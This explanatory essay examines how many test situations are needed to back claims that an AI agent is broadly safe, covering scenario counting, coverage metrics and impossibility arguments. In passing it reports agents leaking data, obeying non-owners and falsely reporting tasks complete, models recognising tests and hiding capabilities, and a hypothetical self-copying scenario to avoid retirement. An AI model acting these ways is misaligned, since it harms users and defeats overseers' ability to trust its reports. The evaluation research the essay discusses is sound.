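# How many situations must be tested to support claims about an AI model's broad propensities?

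## What is a broad propensity, and why might current evidence be too thin to establish one?

An AI model's propensity is what it tends to do under given conditions, whereas a capability is what it is able to do. A model that can write a convincing phishing email but refuses nearly every request for one has the capability but not the propensity. Some propensities are narrow, such as a habit of closing replies with a question. A developer who calls a model safe, honest or aligned (roughly, having goals that agree with human values) is claiming a broad propensity, one that covers how the model behaves across most of the settings in which people may use it.

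Developers and outside evaluators support claims about a model's propensities largely by putting the model in a limited number of situations and recording what it does. Regulators have begun to care about the results. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company safety frameworks, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a model's propensities, along with its capabilities, among the sources of systemic risk that developers should analyse. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists some of the Code's examples, all of them broad: misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness, and discriminatory bias.

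Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that claims about a model's broad propensities, such as safety, require information about a very large number of situations, and that evaluators do not yet have enough evidence to support them. They do not say how many situations are needed. Working that out requires first deciding what counts as a situation and exactly what it means to call a model "safe".

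### An office agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so its outputs become actions. The scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls.

A firm might install such an agent, which its vendor describes as safe, and give it access to staff email, shared files and a console for running code. An accountant asks it to send the quarterly figures to the auditors. The scaffold passes the request to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a command to search the files. The scaffold executes the command and returns forty file names. The model opens a few of them, writes a short script to add up a column, then drafts and sends the message. One complete attempt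 at a task like this is called a run.

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents of this kind and wrote up eleven case studies. The agents had email accounts, file systems, persistent memory and the ability to execute commands. Some disclosed sensitive information or obeyed people who did not own them. Several reported that a task was complete when the state of the computer showed it was not.

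A situation is everything about a deployment that can affect what the agent does: the task, the user, the instructions, the tools, the data, the history and the stakes. The accountant's request is a single task that can arise in many situations. The auditors' address may be right or one letter off. A spreadsheet of salaries may be in the same folder. The request may be the first of the day or the two-hundredth, and the figures may already be public or may move the share price tomorrow. Even two runs in the same situation can end differently, because LLMs usually generate text with some randomness.

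Showing that the agent *can* do something takes comparatively little evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use the definition from Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), on which, roughly, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. A handful of successful runs is decent evidence for that, but tendencies are harder to establish. If the agent sends ten emails to the right people, we know how it behaved in those ten situations, but not what it would do if an address were one letter off.

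The two also call for different mathematics. More of a capability never hurts, while a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the example of a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of 50% and 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and a model can miss it by being reckless or by being timid. In the usual formula from educational testing, the probability of success rises with a capability $\theta$ and falls with the difficulty $b$ of the task:

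$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $a$ sets how steep the curve is. For a propensity Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Success is now likely only while $\theta$ lies in a band between $b_l$ and $b_u$, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The task fixes the band. The formula describes the model by a single number, $\theta$, and assumes that this number stays the same across tasks as long as the model's instructions do. Changing the instructions can change $\theta$. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method to further traits, experimenters move a model up and down the scale by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of its input. The rest of the dispute is about whether, under fixed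 instructions, one number can describe something like safety across all tasks.

### Three claims in one word

A buyer who hears that the office agent is "safe" could take that to mean at least three things. For each situation $s$, let $w(s)$ be the share of all use that falls in $s$, $g(s)$ the agent's mean score over runs in $s$, and $f(s)$ the probability that a run in $s$ ends in a particular failure, such as confidential material going to an outsider.

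An *average claim* is about mean behaviour over a set of situations, and people mostly make it in order to compare. "The agent handles confidential data correctly in 98% of tasks, against 95% for last year's version" is an average claim about

$$\sum_{s} w(s)\,g(s).$$

A representative sample of situations gives sufficient reason to believe a claim about a broad propensity. Each kind of situation should appear about as often as it does in real use, and there should be enough situations that luck cannot explain the result. The mix of situations can change the score considerably. If an agent scores 99% on ordinary requests and 80% when a hostile email is in the inbox, it will score 89.5% on a test set split evenly between the two. At a firm where one task in 200 involves a hostile email, the same agent would score 98.9%. Both figures are correct. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing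 propensity tests in general for reducing behaviour to a single score that depends on the benchmark's mix of situations.

A *rate claim* puts a ceiling on a given failure: "fewer than one task in 100,000 ends with confidential material going to an outsider", or

$$\sum_{s} w(s)\,f(s) < \varepsilon.$$

The failure rate is also an average, of a quantity that is 1 when the failure happens and 0 when it does not. It is much harder to estimate than other averages because $\varepsilon$ is small, so evaluators need a great many runs before an absence of failures is meaningful evidence. They also have to notice the failures, which is difficult with agents that report success after failing.

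Then there is the *universal claim*, that the agent behaves acceptably in every relevant situation:

$$f(s) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } s,$$

with $\delta$ at zero or some tolerable level. The weights have dropped out, so it makes no difference how seldom a situation comes up. One bad situation refutes the claim, and no sample short of the whole set can establish it by sampling alone. Its warrant has to come from somewhere else, from a reason why the failure cannot happen. If the scaffold has no tool for sending anything outside the firm, the agent will not email the payroll to a stranger in any situation, whatever the model tends to do. (This is one good reason to assess the configured system with its actual permissions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, recommends, and not the model alone.)

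Evidence that settles one of these claims may be nearly useless for another. The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* are enough to refute a universal claim about the agents in that laboratory. But they give almost no information about how often those agents behave a certain way, because the researchers were looking for problems and chose which cases to report.

### The argument

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt an assumption they call *situation-generalization*, which is that one can generalise a model's behaviour with sufficient confidence across the relevant real-world situations. They argue against it in Appendix A of their paper, and their argument can be laid out as premises as follows.

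1. A claim about a broad propensity such as safety concerns the situations in which someone may realistically deploy the agent and in which it could cause harm.
2. Neither of those two conditions narrows the field much, so a very large number of situations remains.
3. Nobody may assume that systems with behaviour as complex as that of LLM agents behave alike in different situations. Predicting them therefore takes extensive evidence from a large variety of situations.
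4. For a propensity like safety, a few strong deviations can change the overall verdict.
5. The evidence available today covers too little of this variety.

They conclude that, for now, warranted generalisations about broad propensities are out of reach.

The opening premise is a definition, and a vendor can avoid it by making a narrower claim. "Safe for sorting incoming mail at this firm, with no permission to send" covers far fewer situations than "safe". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young complain that people who build tests seldom narrow their claims in this way. One of their examples is TrustLLM, a much-cited set of tests. TrustLLM describes itself as a comprehensive study of the trustworthiness of LLMs and notes no general limit on how far results for bare models extend to agents.

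The two conditions, realistic deployment and the capacity for harm, still leave a very large number of situations. Realistic deployment excludes little because firms connect agents to whatever systems they have. Jackson and Khan, at the Vector Institute in Toronto, describe agents with access to email, code repositories, databases and the open web, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a sharp rise during 2025 both in deployments and in how much agents do on their own. The capacity for harm also excludes little, because even routine office work can cause harm. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, starts from the observation that agents with access to emails and documents can expose sensitive information even when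 the user's request is benign, so a task as ordinary as sending figures to an auditor could end in a leak.

However, a large number of possible situations does not by itself mean that evaluators need a large number of tests. The margin of error of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. The same would be true of an average over the office agent's situations, if evaluators could draw them at random from the agent's future use. The number of situations is by itself a decisive obstacle only to establishing a universal claim by checking cases. For claims about averages and rates, it causes problems because it is hard to draw a fair sample from deployments that have not happened yet, and because irregular behaviour makes even a slightly unrepresentative sample a bad guide.

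The appendix gives two versions of its premise about irregular behaviour in one sentence: the behaviour of such systems "simply is not—or cannot be assumed to be—sufficiently similar in other situations". The bolder version, that behaviour is not sufficiently similar, is an empirical claim that evidence could refute. The cautious version, that similarity cannot be assumed, only puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to generalise, and the argument depends on this version. There is some evidence on each side. The UK AI Security Institute, reporting on joint tests of agents with other countries, recalls from earlier rounds that small changes in method can shift the results considerably. However, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark successfully predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is the kind of regularity the premise rules out assuming.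 Still, their four traits included a preference for red over blue and a taste for risk, and they measured them with easy multiple-choice questions. That is a long way from showing that a model that does not leak the payroll from one inbox will not leak it from the next. Judging how consistent models are in practice requires a fuller look at the experiments.

The premise about strong deviations is mostly statistical, but it also involves a judgement about severity. In an example with invented numbers, one office agent sends a message to the wrong colleague inside the firm in one task out of 100, which wastes about 10 dollars of somebody's time. A second agent makes no mistakes except when an urgent request, a forged address and an open payroll folder occur together. This happens once in 20,000 tasks, and each time the agent mails the payroll to a stranger, which costs 500,000 dollars. The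 second agent completes more tasks correctly, 99.995% against 99%, but its expected harm is 25 dollars per task, compared with 10 cents for the first.

An evaluator who drew 500 tasks at random would see no failures from the dangerous agent about 39 times in 40, and around five failures from the clumsy one. Rare, severe failures are therefore a problem for claims about average harm as well as for universal claims, because the average depends on events that a moderate sample will usually miss. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a related point elsewhere in the paper, that catastrophic risks may show up only in a very few edge cases.

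The last premise compares the evidence at hand with the evidence required. We can count the situations evaluators test, but how many they need depends on the claim and on how regular the model's behavior is, so nobody can judge the shortfall from the size of a test suite alone. A raw count may also overstate the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment. A model with this evaluation awareness may behave differently in a test that exactly copies an office than it would in the office itself, and the test would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in deployment than the evaluator thinks.

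It is unclear which of the three claims the appendix is meant to challenge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define propensities as behavioural tendencies, which sounds like an average. Later in the paper, they describe the notion of safety behind these tests as focused on preventing dangerous outputs for any realistic input, which is close to universal. Their argument is very strong against the universal claim but a good deal weaker against a modest average claim, such as that one version of the office agent leaks less than another on the firm's usual work, because a few hundred well-chosen situations might be enough to support that.

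### Why not test it like a car?

The appendix considers the obvious objection that testers don't check every relevant situation in many other areas, so they shouldn't need to for an AI agent. For example, a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because its behaviour will be similar enough in the situations that the testers skipped.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young answer that the inference works for cars because of that similarity, but is not justified for complex systems such as LLM agents. A tester who measures a car's stopping distance at 50 and at 100 kilometres an hour can estimate it well at 80, since the distance grows smoothly with speed. The office agent's situations do not lie on a scale like that. No law guarantees that its behaviour when given "send the figures to the auditors" will be similar to its behaviour when given "send the figures to the auditors, the new address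 is below".

A few tests suffice for the car, though, because engineers understand how brakes work and people have driven millions of similar cars for decades. The tests confirm that the new car belongs to a familiar type, and this background knowledge supports conclusions about conditions that were not tested. Human drivers are at least as complicated as office agents, yet a driving test lasts well under an hour. The authorities then let people who pass drive for decades in places where the examiner never saw them drive. This is tolerable because there is a long record of how people who pass the test drive afterwards. So complexity alone does not rule out generalising from a few tests. A better reading of the appendix is that agents are complex and that nobody yet has the background knowledge to link the tested cases to the untested ones.

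### The step from answers to actions

Situation-generalization is a side issue in the paper. The paper mainly criticizes what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call *scaffold-generalization*, the assumption that a model's responses to written descriptions carry over to its behaviour in real situations once it has a scaffold. The tests that rely on this assumption are questionnaires, in which an evaluator describes a scenario to a bare LLM and asks what is right or what the model would do. One item in TrustLLM casts the model as a babysitter and has it judge two actions, exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe and entertained. Almost any model would get this right, and the answer is little evidence of how an agent would act.

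They list four differences between answering and acting: the inputs, the possible outputs, the ongoing interaction with an environment, and the internal processing. Their best example concerns the inputs. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then answers whether it will. In the agent version, the model receives a stream of office clutter: colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade to a new model, and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody asks it a question or mentions copying. The agent would have to work out that the upgrade means its own replacement and that the folder offers a way to avoid it.

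*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its definitions. It treats a reply to a single query as evidence of model behaviour, and as agent behaviour only when the reply is part of an unfolding task, interaction or consequential setting.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite what they call preliminary evidence that models can behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests inside an agent scaffold, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

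*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a larger and more direct experiment with more mixed results. It tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, once directly and once inside each of three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts, delegates them and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, in large part because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options. The third scaffold's effect also differed between models. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

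Averaged over models, results generalized to two of the three scaffolds, but for a particular model in a particular scaffold, generalization could fail badly in either direction. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The models in this study were still answering benchmark questions and had no inbox from which to leak information, so behavior could well change more when models go from answering questions to taking actions.

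It helps to keep the two assumptions separate because an evaluator can remove one and still rely on the other. If she stops asking questions and runs the real office agent, in its real scaffold, on a copy of the firm's files, she no longer needs to infer actions from answers. But she still has results only from the situations she built. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young likewise argue that generalising across situations would remain a serious challenge even if a model's answers were accurate for each particular situation. The distinction is a bit artificial, because an agent's tools are part of both its scaffold and its situation. Outside developers can also put a model into their own scaffolds, so variety in scaffolds multiplies the variety in situations.

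### Limits of the argument

The reasoning in Appendix A takes only two paragraphs, which is short for such a sweeping conclusion. It doesn't give the number of relevant situations, the number that evaluators test, or an estimate of how many would be enough. The key sentence uses the verb "posit" for the claim that warranted generalisations seem out of reach with present amounts of evidence. That is a fair description, because the appendix gives no separate support for the premise that present evidence covers too little.

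Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also word their claim too strongly when they rule out any warranted generalisation across "a non-trivial amount of situations". Taken literally, this would stop the firm from concluding anything about next week's routine mail from a year of similar mail, which cannot be what they mean. The qualifier that follows, about what broad propensities require, suggests that they are ruling out only generalisations that broad.

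Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young deliberately consider only behavioural evidence, and they say in a footnote that they expect their main considerations not to transfer to assessments of a model's internals. If researchers could identify the mechanism that makes an agent withhold confidential files and show that it operates whatever the inbox contains, they would understand that mechanism roughly as engineers understand brakes, and might then learn a lot from a few tests. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough for rigorous safety evaluation.

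The conclusion is about what people are entitled to claim, so it would hold even if the office agent were perfectly safe in every situation it will ever meet. A few severe failures can be enough reason to stop calling an agent safe, but even many successes are not enough to justify calling it safe in the first place. Perhaps for this reason, the paper recommends testing for something narrower than broad propensities. It suggests using theory to choose the test cases that reveal most about a specific threat, such as situations that give an agent an incentive to behave dangerously.

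## How large is the space of situations an AI agent can meet?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the number of relevant situations very large but don't give a figure. Estimates can range from a few hundred to a number with 5,001 digits, depending on what is counted. Some of the largest estimates have almost no bearing on how many tests an evaluator needs.

### Counting texts

The biggest figure comes from counting inputs. An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As an illustration, take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of exactly 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words of English. Each position has 100,000 options, so the number of possible inputs is

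$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}.$$

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones is still enormous. If a writer had only two reasonable choices for each token, there would be $2^{1000}$ sensible texts, or about $10^{301}$.

A better reason to ignore the number is that most differences between texts don't matter. An evaluator who has tested "Please send the figures to the auditors" will usually learn little from also testing "Could you send the auditors the figures?" This is an empirical bet, since models do sometimes react to small changes in wording. The figure counts every distinct message, but we need the number of situations that differ in ways that could change what the agent does.

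Engineers who test self-driving cars ran into this problem earlier. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains that they describe traffic at three levels. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car overtakes a tractor on a country road". A logical scenario adds ranges for things like speed and road width, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. One logical scenario can contain infinitely many concrete ones, because speed varies continuously. The number of cases to test therefore depends on the step size the tester chooses. The same range of speeds, from 60 to 100 kilometres an hour, gives five cases in steps of ten and 41 in steps of one.

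### Counting combinations of factors

It is more useful to list the factors that might affect the agent and multiply the numbers of values they can take. For the office agent, ten factors might be the task, the user, the standing instructions, the tools, the data within reach, the history, the stakes, the time pressure, how closely anyone is watching, and whether somebody has planted hostile or false content. If each factor has ten possible values, there are $10^{10}$, or ten billion, combinations. These numbers are again illustrative, but the method is published. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines the size of a driving system's scenario space as the product of the ranges of its continuous parameters and the numbers of values of its discrete ones.

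Running each of the ten billion combinations once would be a large task, but not an impossible one. At a dollar a run, it would cost ten billion dollars. At a minute a run, it would take one machine 19,000 years, or 10,000 machines about two years.

The figure depends mostly on how many factors and values we list. Ten factors with two values each give 1,024 combinations, while twenty factors with ten values each give $10^{20}$. Nobody has measured how many factors affect an LLM agent's behavior, so this kind of estimate can be off by a factor of a billion even when the arithmetic is correct.

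Multiplying also counts combinations that never occur, such as a forged address in the inbox of an agent that has no access to email. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives an example from another field, recognizing people's activities from wearable motion sensors. One of its data sets has 14 activities, six bins for the tilt of the sensor and three for the intensity of movement, which makes 252 possible combinations. Only 78 appeared in 1,533 five-second recordings, but the recordings came from two people. Some of the missing 174 combinations are probably impossible and others would turn up with more people, but these data don't show which.

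Long runs multiply the number of situations further. Suppose the office agent takes 30 steps to finish a job and has 20 possible commands at each step. That gives $20^{30}$ routes, or about $10^{39}$. Even with only two sensible commands at each step, there are about a billion routes from each starting point, or about $10^{19}$ across ten billion starting points. Each route leads to different situations, because the agent's history is part of its situation. Twenty commands may be a low guess, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that some developers give agents a keyboard and mouse, with which an agent could in principle do anything a remote worker can.

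Traffic has a similar explosion, and here there is a published lower bound. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) considers a country road on which $n$ cars want to overtake a tractor while $m$ cars come the other way. The number of concrete scenarios is at least

$$(n!)^2 \binom{m+n}{n}.$$

For five cars in each direction, the formula gives 3,628,800 possible manoeuvres, and for ten in each direction it gives about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. It does not account for exact speeds and distances.

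Evaluators can sample these routes instead of listing them all. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) treats a situation as a starting state plus rules for how things develop from there. The tester sets up the starting state and lets the system act. An evaluator can do the same with the office agent, and repeated runs will then sample the routes about as often as the agent takes them. The agent would practically never take the vast majority of the $10^{39}$ routes, so they hardly matter for estimating how often leaks happen, although they do matter for a claim that no route at all ends in a leak.

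### How driving engineers cut the space down

Carmakers specify an operational design domain for an automated car rather than claiming that it is safe everywhere. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) defines this domain as the operating conditions that a system is designed for, including the environment, geography, time of day and type of road. An example would be motorways in dry weather during the day. A vendor who sells an agent only for sorting incoming mail similarly limits the situations it is meant to handle, but a general office agent comes with no such limits.

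The number of situations grows quickly even within a design domain. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 driving behaviours and combines each with six layers of conditions, one of which covers weather, lighting and road grip. It gives no total, but if each layer had just ten settings, there would be 21 million families of scenarios, each with its own pass criteria.

Hawkins and Alexander worked with a space small enough to nearly fill. They simulated a simple car that had to find a target on a road map, and sorted the maps by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each distance into six levels gives $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ cells, and they say a real application would have far more. They compared two ways of testing. The first generated 20,000 maps and ran only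 those that landed in an empty cell, which filled about 170 cells. The second ran randomly generated maps for the same amount of computing time and filled about 78.

Hawkins and Alexander also planted seven faults in the car's software to see which method would find more. The method that had covered more than twice as many cells did only very slightly better. They suspect that their software was too simple to show the benefit, and they had deliberately picked faults that were easy to trigger. That seems a fair explanation, but counts of cells can still mislead, because a test set can cover far more of the space and find hardly any more faults if the faults don't depend on the extra cells.

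### Counting what people actually ask for

Another approach is to count the tasks people actually give AI agents. Suppose, for illustration, that they give a billion a day. That is 365 billion a year, enough to cover each of the ten billion combinations above about 36 times if the tasks were spread evenly.

People ask for the same few things over and over, so a year of records would contain millions of cases of some combinations and none of others. The records are therefore a good guide to what is common, but their total number is a poor guide to what is missing. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) makes this distinction for driving. A set of test scenarios may cover everything relevant in the recorded data without covering everything relevant in the whole design domain, because the data may have gaps.

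*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners at several companies in the driving industry keep adding road data and generated scenarios to their test collections, but described no established way to decide when they have enough. Driving has a physical setting, a traffic code and a fairly short list of things that a car can do, so it would be surprising if evaluators of office agents were closer to having one.

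### The chance that the next case is new

We can estimate how much a record leaves out without knowing how large the space is. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn, notes its colour and puts it back. The missing mass is the probability that the next ball has a colour that has not yet been drawn.

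The Good-Turing estimate is the number of colours that have come up exactly once, divided by the number of draws:

$$\text{chance that the next case is of a new kind} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 tasks at random from an office agent's work and sorts them into kinds, and 1,200 of the tasks are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next task is of a kind the evaluator has never seen is then $1{,}200/10{,}000$, or about 12%.

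To see why this works, pick one of the 10,000 tasks and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new on arrival only if no other task in the sample was of its kind, and that is true of 1,200 of them. The algebra says the same. If kind $x$ has probability $p_x$, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ draws is $\sum_x n\,p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1},$$

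and this is exactly the expected chance that a draw is of a new kind when $n-1$ others came before it.

With 10,000 cases, chance typically shifts the estimate by about a percentage point or less, but the estimate is much less reliable in small samples. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when an algorithm has searched long enough, warns that a rule based on it alone may therefore stop too early. The estimate also assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the sample, so the 12% would be out of date if the firm connected the agent to its bank account.

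The 12% is the share of future use that will involve unfamiliar kinds of task, not a failure rate or the share of kinds that remain undiscovered. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into a part from well-supported cases and a part from the rest, which shows how this share limits what one can say about performance. If the agent behaves well in 99.9% of tasks of familiar kinds and nobody knows how it behaves in the other 12% of use, its overall score could be anywhere from 87.9% to 99.9%.

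An evaluator with a random sample still knows something about the 12% of tasks whose kinds are missing from it. Each of the 1,200 one-off tasks was of a new kind when it came up, so the agent's behaviour in them is evidence about how it handles new kinds. Suppose it leaked data in 6 of those 1,200 tasks and in 4 of the remaining 8,800. A reasonable estimate is that it leaks in about 0.5% of tasks of new kinds, about 0.05% of tasks of familiar kinds, and 0.1% of tasks overall. The unseen kinds do not invalidate the overall estimate, because new kinds appear in a random sample about as often as in real use. Even if the agent had leaked nothing, though, the unseen kinds would prevent the evaluator from concluding that it never leaks in any kind of situation.

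A tester can calculate how many random tasks it takes to have a good chance of seeing every kind of task, down to a chosen level of rarity. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, in which a collector buys packets until the set is complete. Suppose the tester wants to see every kind that makes up at least one task in 10,000. There can be at most 10,000 such kinds, and each has a chance of at most $e^{-n/10{,}000}$ of being absent from $n$ random tasks. A sample of about 122,000 tasks brings the chance of missing any of them below 5%. Rarer kinds may still be absent.

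### How finely to draw the kinds

All of this takes the kinds as given, and someone has to draw them. The same 10,000 tasks can support almost any answer, as these invented numbers show:

| How the evaluator sorts 10,000 tasks | Tasks that are the only one of their kind | Estimated chance that the next task is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is office work | 0 | 0% |
| By type of task | 3 | 0.03% |
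| By type of task, tools and recipient | 1,200 | 12% |
| Also by the data within reach and the history | 6,500 | 65% |
| By the exact text the model reads | 10,000 | 100% |

Pal and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. As they divided the activity records into 14, then 44, then 78 states, the share of the data in states with few examples rose. With even finer divisions, about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples. They got about the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They describe such states as effectively unseen, which is an overstatement, since some may have as many as four examples. The hospital result is also unsurprising, because 275 admissions are few for so many diagnoses.

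Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) point out in *Situation coverage*, a report on testing autonomous robots, that any grouping of situations relies on what they call a uniformity hypothesis. This is the assumption that the system will behave the same in every situation in a group, or at least fail in the same way. They think a measure of coverage is worth little without some theory that makes the assumption plausible. The theory could come from experience of what has caused trouble for similar systems, or from a model of how the system works.

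In the previous section's example, an office agent mailed out the payroll whenever an urgent request, a forged address and an open payroll folder coincided, which happened once in 20,000 tasks. An evaluator who sorts by type of task will file that case under "sending email" with thousands of harmless ones, and will think the category well covered. If she sorts by urgency, address and open folders instead, the case gets its own category, and she will at least know that the combination exists. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would still miss it about 61% of the time.

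She can sort situations only by factors she has thought of. In one example from the 2015 report, a robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testers who try all three may never notice that the robot cannot handle snow sensibly. The Good-Turing estimate does not reveal this gap, because a snowy day filed under "icy" does not count as new.

The right number of kinds of situation therefore depends on the agent as well as on the world. Two kinds would be enough for an agent whose behaviour depended only on whether the address was correct, even if the office could produce billions of combinations. But if the agent's behaviour depended on the exact wording of each message, hardly any grouping would be safe. Counting situations cannot show which of these cases an agent is closer to.

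### Are the possible conditions infinite?

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion piece in Scientific American, takes the argument from size to its extreme. Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, summarises what he regards as a proof, published in *AI & Society*. He argues that users can give an LLM an uncountable number of prompts, and that the LLM can end up in an uncountable number of situations. He concludes that the number of functions (rules that map inputs to outputs) it may have learned is infinite for all practical purposes, while tests only ever cover a tiny subset of conditions.

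He compares two such functions. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything anybody could observe before that date fits both. He concludes that no research can establish which one a model has learned until it is too late, and that safety testing provides at best an illusion of safety.

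"Uncountable" is wrong if taken literally. A model with a limited input length and a finite vocabulary has a finite number of possible inputs, such as the $10^{5000}$ above. But the argument doesn't require infinitely many situations, because the problem arises whenever even one is untested. If an agent could only ever meet eleven situations and an evaluator had tested ten of them, her evidence would fit "good in all eleven" and "good in these ten and bad in the eleventh" equally well.

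This is the old problem of induction, and it applies to everything people have learned from experience. All observations of falling objects fit the theory that gravity will stop next January. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with the theory that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The date in Arvan's example has passed, but a later one would work just as well. If a belief were unwarranted whenever an alternative fit the same data, nobody would be entitled to expect gravity next year. We are entitled to expect it, so a belief can be warranted without ruling out every alternative.

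If Arvan's proof defeats safety tests, it also defeats his own alternative to them. He thinks that adequate behaviour can only come from the means that societies use on people, such as police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But all the evidence that deterrence works on a given model or person also fits the rule "comply until midnight on some future date".

His comparison with chess doesn't support his argument either. He cites estimates of between $10^{111}$ and $10^{123}$ possibilities in the game to show how quickly combinations grow. But despite the game's size, people confidently rank chess programs after a few hundred or a few thousand games, because a ranking is a claim about average performance.

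Arvan has a better argument, which doesn't depend on how many misaligned functions there are. He writes that LLMs can tell when someone is testing them and can hide what they are able to do. Falling objects have no such abilities, so there is a specific reason to take the rule "behave well until it matters" more seriously than its counterpart about gravity. How seriously depends on how likely training is to produce a model that follows the rule. We can't infer that likelihood from the existence of infinitely many misaligned functions, because their combined probability might be one in a million or 99%.

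A more modest defence of induction doesn't require ruling anything out. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) connects the alignment problem to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's work. Schurz shows that some methods of learning from the track records of other methods do about as well, in the long run, as the best of those methods, because the gap in errors per prediction shrinks towards zero. He doesn't try to show that induction will succeed, but his result is a good reason to keep learning from a model's record even when its next response is unpredictable. The result is less reassuring where a single error could be catastrophic, because it allows mistakes along the way.

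### Proofs that nobody can verify alignment

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers procedures that examine an AI system and judge whether it is aligned. Such a procedure is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, with the standard applying to every possible input, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three properties, although any two are possible together.

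According to the theorem about computation, one of two theorems, no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. For ordinary feedforward networks, this follows because checking such properties is NP-complete, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P is not equal to NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, but Agarwal notes that deployed LLMs are not strictly in this class because they have fixed input lengths and finite precision. NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every network, but it doesn't determine how hard a particular network would be to check.

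The other theorem is more relevant to the dispute about testing. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Suppose that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems, one aligned and the other not, that give identical outputs on the whole set. A procedure that tries only those inputs must give both systems the same verdict. It is unsound if it passes both and incomplete if it rejects both.

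The proof is valid for procedures that use only outputs, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair of systems, like Arvan's pair of functions, exists for every finite test set. Agarwal defends the assumption by arguing that any worthwhile standard must cover more than a fixed list of tests, which is reasonable if the goal is a guarantee for every input.

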